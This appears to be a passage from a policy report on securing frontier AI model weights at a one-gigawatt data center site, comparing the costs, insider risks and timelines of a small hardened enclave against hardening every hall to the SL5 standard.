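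On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the new storehouse. They painted slogans on its outer wall, splashed it with blood and hammered on the concrete. The Energy Department's inspector general found that sensors had detected them, but that guards were used to false alarms and that a camera they needed to check this one had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance.

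The Y-12 incident is a warning about large perimeters, because protesters with ordinary tools got past armed guards, sensors and multiple fences. Guards at a gigawatt campus would have many more innocent explanations for strange noises and open panels because of repairs. The storehouse wall kept the protesters away from the uranium, which supports putting a small, strong barrier around the most valuable material. But they carried no explosives and had not come to steal anything, so they did not really test the wall.

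The comparison with AI weights fails in an important way, because stored uranium is not in use across the site, whereas a training run loads the weights into every participating accelerator. If Y-12 had needed to keep a complete set of its uranium in each of a thousand workshops, one storehouse would not have solved its problem. Staff can also discover a uranium theft by weighing and counting what remains, but copying a model leaves the original untouched.

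Y-12's planners also wanted the new processing plant inside the smaller perimeter, because workers there would handle uranium outside the storehouse. Their plan is therefore more like a compute enclave than a storage vault.

### The advantage of one perimeter

If every hall is hardened, the developer does not have to predict which accelerators will hold protected weights. Schedulers can move training, evaluation and inference between buildings without sending a covered model into an ordinary hall by mistake. If a model turns out to be more capable than expected, it is already in a hardened building. A developer with a small enclave would have to move the model, and copies in the ordinary halls might already have been exposed.

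The perimeter also guards against sabotage in halls that hold no covered weights. These benefits are greatest for a developer that expects to use nearly the whole site for covered models and cannot tolerate interruptions. If a developer needs only one building, much of the protection would cover halls that hold nothing an SL5 attacker would want to copy.

### More insiders

The main weakness of hardening the whole campus is the number of people inside. On the estimates above, the whole campus needs about 137 custodians and a single-building enclave about 17, not counting leave or overlap between duties. The enclave's number is within the "low tens" that some of RAND's experts considered necessary for secure weights.

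Suppose, purely for illustration, that a foreign service has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recruiting any given custodian, independently of the others. The chance that it recruits at least one of *n* is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This gives 1.7 percent for 17 custodians and 12.8 percent for 137. The real probabilities are unknown, and a service would concentrate on the most vulnerable people instead of trying everyone equally. A larger staff gives it more people to choose from.

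The two-person rule lowers the risk because one recruit cannot work alone, but the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of staff. Seventeen custodians form 136 pairs, and 137 form 9,316. If any two could work together anywhere on campus, eight times as many staff would form 68 times as many pairs who might collude. Restricting each custodian to one building would reduce the total to about 1,100, and assigning shifts at random would make it harder for two recruits to arrange to work together.

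Restricting custodians to particular buildings would also limit what one recruited insider could reach, though any hall that runs a covered model contains complete copies of it. The operator would lose some flexibility, because it could no longer send its best technicians wherever a fault occurred. To control insider risk on a hardened campus, the developer would have to divide staff and halls into something close to separate enclaves.

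## Sizing and costing both designs on a one-gigawatt site

On a one-gigawatt site, building every hall to Red Zone standards would add about $5.3 billion to construction, or 11 percent of what a new site might cost. With guards, vetting and lost computing, whole-campus hardening would cost about $1.1 billion a year, compared with about $6 million for a storage vault. A compute enclave costs less than hardening the campus until covered models need about 70 percent of the accelerators. Under other reasonable assumptions, that threshold ranges from 55 to 86 percent.

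### The site

Abilene's eight planned buildings are a convenient model because together they would use nearly one gigawatt. Each has about 700 racks and 103 megawatts of computing equipment, or 147 kilowatts per rack. In a cost model of a typical US site, Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other overheads bring an AI data center's energy use to 1.14 times that of its computing equipment. But the site also needs spare capacity for hot days and peak loads, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts total power capacity at about 1.3 times that of the computing equipment. These ratios give 168 to 191 kilowatts per rack. At 180 kilowatts, the eight buildings' 5,600 racks, with 400,000 GPUs, need about one gigawatt.

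A separate estimate supports this. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein put the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt and $5.9 million per GB200 rack. Those figures imply about 5,900 racks per gigawatt, or about 169 kilowatts per rack.

The buildings have about 4 million square feet of floor space, or 714 square feet per rack. Most of that is aisles, electrical rooms, cooling equipment and other support areas.

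Newer hardware costs more. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a 2026 estimate from the manufacturer Foxconn, and NVIDIA has given a figure of $50 billion to $60 billion. The calculations below use $47 billion as the price of a new site, but take the rack count from the GB200 generation because its layout is better documented.

### Four protected areas

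The storage vault keeps one full checkpoint a day for a year, which comes to about 5.1 petabytes at 14 TB each. Meta's storage system for Llama 3 held 32 TB per server, so the vault would need 160 such servers, or ten racks of 16. A 2,000-square-foot room would be ample.

The second option is a compute enclave for limited internal inference. An egress cap of 100 kB per second can serve about 5,000 AI agents if nine-tenths of what they write stays inside. At 50 tokens per second each, the agents would generate 250,000 tokens per second. That takes about 4,000 GPUs, or 56 racks, at the speed Scher and Thiergart used for Llama 3 405B. A larger enclave would produce more outgoing text than the link could carry.

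The third option is a compute enclave for all training with the covered model, including the machines that generate samples for reinforcement learning. It might take up four of the eight buildings, but that is a guess because its size depends on the developer's plans. The fourth option is the whole campus.

| Option | Racks | Power | Floor area | Custodians with unescorted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
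| Storage vault | 10 (storage only) | 0.1 MW | 2,000 sq ft | About 10 |
| Enclave for internal inference | 56 | 10 MW | 40,000 sq ft | About 10 |
| Enclave for training and sampling | 2,800 | 500 MW | 2 million sq ft | About 70 |
| Whole campus | 5,600 | 1,000 MW | 4 million sq ft | About 137 |

The two smallest options need about the same number of custodians because keeping two on duty around the clock takes eight or nine people, no matter how little there is to repair.

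### The construction premium

The best official source for the extra cost of secure construction is old. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) expired in 2014, but it breaks the premium into parts that planners can add up. Each part is a multiple of the price per square foot of an ordinary administrative building. For a large, shielded SCIF in the United States in the highest threat category, the factors are:

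| Reason for the extra cost | Construction | Security labor |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area of 50,000 square feet or more | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Highest threat category | 0 | 0.90 |
| Radio shielding | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Availability of labor | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 1.40 | 1.30 |

Security labor, mainly watching the builders, makes up nearly half the premium, and a developer cannot postpone it until the building is finished.

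The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *SAS Standard Design Program Areas* gives a more recent base price of $487 per square foot, for a large headquarters under construction in late 2023. Multiplying that by 2.7 gives a premium of about $1,315 per square foot, or $5.3 billion for the campus. Without shielding, and in the lowest threat category, the factors add up to 1.5 and the premium falls to about $730 per square foot.

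An office price is a better base for the Corps' factors than a data center price, because much of a data center's price is for electrical and cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that everything except the computing hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $2,900 per square foot at this site. Applying the factors to that price would give a premium of $31 billion, which would include almost three more sets of transformers and chillers that a secure hall doesn't need.

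Private estimates are much lower. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot, while Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average of $350 to $1,000. These figures appear to cover the whole cost of a SCIF, not just the premium, and many of those SCIFs are probably offices without full shielding.

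However, the 2012 factors predate the tighter rules on radio shielding issued in 2025. The standard military building prices in DoD's current pricing guide (DoD, 2026) also exclude cybersecurity, the installation of intrusion detection systems, and anti-terrorism measures beyond the minimum. The Corps' figure is therefore a reasonable central estimate for a shielded building, with $500 as a low alternative.

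### The cost formula

To combine construction with running costs, the formula spreads the premium over the life of the building:

yearly cost = 0.13 × area × premium + guards and vetting + share of output lost × value of output

The factor of 0.13 comes from Epoch AI's cost model and covers both the wear on a building and the return that investors expect.

The value of output is harder to determine because developers do not sell everything they compute. The annual cost of owning and running the site is a cautious substitute, since a developer presumably expects to get at least that much value from it. Epoch AI estimates this cost at $8.5 million per megawatt of computing equipment, or about $7 billion for this site. The figure would be nearly $11 billion if chips lasted three years and just under $6 billion if they lasted seven. Foxconn's prices for Vera Rubin also give about $11 billion.

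We assume that a custodian costs $400,000 a year, including vetting and cover for leave, and that a guard costs $200,000 a year. Each building would need about 25 guards to staff six positions around the clock. Each of the two small options has two such positions.

We assume that 5 percent of output is lost. Four percentage points are for confidential computing, based on NVIDIA's inference tests, and one is for slower repairs. The repair allowance is generous. With 100 GPU faults a day, the campus would lose 1 percent of its output only if each fault idled a whole rack for 13 hours longer than in an ordinary hall, or a four-GPU server for ten days longer.

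| Option | Construction premium, paid once | Premium per year | Guards and vetting per year | Lost output per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage vault | $3 million | $0.4 million | $6 million | None | $6 million |
| Enclave for internal inference | $56 million | $7 million | $6 million | $4 million | $17 million |
| Enclave for training and sampling | $2.6 billion | $342 million | $48 million | $175 million | $565 million |
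| Whole campus | $5.3 billion | $684 million | $95 million | $350 million | $1.13 billion |

The two smallest options use the Corps' higher factors for smaller spaces. The whole-campus row assumes that every accelerator works on the covered model.

Staff are the main cost of a vault. Construction is the main cost of the large options as long as they lose less than about 10 percent of their output. At 10 percent, the lost output is worth about $700 million a year, roughly the same as the yearly share of the construction premium. The threshold falls to about 6 percent if output is worth $11 billion, and to under 4 percent if the premium is $500 per square foot, which is roughly the share of output that inference already loses with confidential computing.

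Repairs alone are unlikely to cause a loss of 10 percent, because each fault would have to idle a whole rack for more than five extra days. Software and procedures could cause a loss that large more easily. If the developer used confidential computing across the campus and it slowed pre-training eightfold, as it did on average in Lee and colleagues' tests of older GPUs, the developer would lose about $6 billion of output a year, more than the one-time cost of hardening every building. A developer should therefore measure this slowdown on its own training runs before debating construction costs.

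### The break-even share

Some of these costs are the same in both designs. Confidential computing, signed code and the egress cap slow the covered model wherever it runs, so they raise the total cost but don't affect which perimeter is cheaper.

A smaller enclave, however, would save the cost of hardening halls that never load the covered model. Hardening the whole campus costs $849 million a year: $684 million for construction, $95 million for guards and vetting, and $70 million for slower repairs. Each percent of the campus that stays outside the enclave therefore saves about $8.5 million a year.

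The enclave has a cost of its own, because its reserved accelerators stand idle when the covered model doesn't need them, while those on a hardened campus could take other jobs. Suppose 5 percent of the enclave's output is lost this way. With *s* as the share of the campus in the enclave, the yearly saving in millions of dollars is:

849 × (1 − *s*) − 0.05 × 7,000 × *s*

The saving reaches zero at *s* = 849 ÷ 1,199, or about 71 percent.

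| Share of the campus running the covered model | Separate enclave, per year | Whole-campus hardening, per year | Saving from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $148 million | $877 million | $729 million |
| 50 percent | $740 million | $989 million | $250 million |
| 90 percent | $1.33 billion | $1.10 billion | −$230 million |

An enclave has to be a whole number of buildings. Compared with hardening all eight, an enclave of five would save about $100 million a year, or 1.4 percent of what the site costs to own and run, while an enclave of six would cost $50 million more. The enclave also has to include machines that never load the weights but still need a Red Zone under the draft SL5 standard, such as those that run a covered model's experiments. A developer that trains in three buildings and runs these experiments in three more would therefore need an enclave of six, which costs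 more than hardening the whole campus.

The uncertain inputs affect the threshold by different amounts:

| Change to one input | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None | 71 percent |
| 2 percent of the enclave idle instead of 5 | 86 percent |
| 10 percent of the enclave idle | 55 percent |
| Premium of $500 per square foot instead of $1,315 | 55 percent |
| Output worth $11 billion a year instead of $7 billion | 62 percent |
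| Slower repairs cost 5 percent of output instead of 1 | 76 percent |
| Guards and vetting cost three times as much | 75 percent |

The idle share affects the result most, and it is a pure guess. A developer can estimate it from its own records of how often jobs move between buildings. Staffing costs are also guesses, but even tripling them barely changes the result. The number of racks, the floor area and the yearly cost of the site are better supported. The protected floor area could be too high, though, because a developer might leave some electrical and cooling rooms outside the barrier. Halving that area would lower the break-even share to about 59 percent.

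None of the changes in the table changes which design is cheaper at a share of 10 or 90 percent. At 50 percent, hardening the whole campus becomes cheaper if a tenth of the enclave is idle and the premium is $500, because together these lower the break-even share to 38 percent.

The formula also leaves out the losses that security is meant to prevent. A developer might pay a few hundred million dollars a year for the hardened campus's better protection against sabotage, or for the enclave's smaller number of insiders. That is as much as the whole cost difference at 50 percent.

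### What six months allows

The SL5 Task Force's six-month target for switching on SL5 assumes that the building already exists. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the target as three to six months. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include protection against stray emissions in the original construction as far as practicable.

At Cushman & Wakefield's estimate of 12 to 24 months or longer for a SCIF, a developer that decides to harden a running building without any preparation would miss the six-month target by at least six months. Under the rules for government facilities, it couldn't use the building for secret work in the meantime. NAVFAC Washington's *SCIF and SAPF Construction* (2022), a presentation from the US Navy's construction office, states that accreditation starts during planning and must be complete before a facility operates. Self-accreditation under the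 draft SL5 standard could save time, but Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether it provides meaningful assurance.

If the building closed for a year, the developer would lose output worth about $875 million and save only about $60 million in electricity. Adding the $660 million construction premium brings the total cost to nearly $1.5 billion, excluding the extra cost of retrofitting that IAPS warns about.

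The alternative is to reserve one building at the design stage. The developer pays the $660 million premium up front, then uses the building for ordinary work until it needs SL5. Ignoring interest, this costs less on average than waiting if the chance of needing the enclave is above:

$660 million ÷ $1.47 billion ≈ 45 percent

If the extra work delayed the building's opening by three months, the developer would lose another $220 million of output and the threshold would rise to about 60 percent. A two-year closure for the retrofit would lower it again. These thresholds also leave out the main reason for preparing, which is that without preparation, a developer whose model becomes dangerous to lose would have to stop using it for a year or more, or keep running it in an ordinary hall.

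Six months would still be tight for a reserved building. The developer would have to clear out other companies' equipment, search for devices planted while the hall was in ordinary use, check the accelerators' firmware and connect the egress cap. It would also need about 17 custodians, and should start vetting them before deciding to activate because vetting takes time. Hardware is a harder limit because preparing the site can't make it available sooner. Thiergart and colleagues say that accelerators with the necessary security features may not be available in time.

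If the developer hardens all eight buildings from the start, it doesn't have to guess which ones the covered model will need. It could activate the whole campus at once, but it would need about 137 vetted custodians instead of 17 and would pay $5.3 billion before knowing whether it needs more than one building.

At this site, each month of delay across the campus would cost about $580 million in lost output if the chips are ready. A three-month delay would cost $1.75 billion, and a nine-month delay would cost as much as the entire construction premium. Phillips-Robins et al. found in *The Compute Coalition* that how quickly a data center gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do.

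| Approach | Construction premium | Output lost before opening or during closure | Ready within six months of a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofit one building | At least $660 million | About $810 million for a one-year closure | No |
| Reserve one building at design stage | $660 million | About $220 million if it opens three months late | Possibly, with vetted staff and suitable accelerators |
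| Harden all eight from the start | $5.3 billion | About $1.75 billion if each opens three months late | Possibly, with eight times as many vetted staff |

The sites that Epoch AI tracks took, or are expected to take, between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. At that pace, a site that breaks ground now would reach one gigawatt between late 2027 and mid-2030. The SL5 Task Force's target is 2028 or 2029, so a developer that wants a protected building by then has to reserve a place for it in the plans it is drawing up now.
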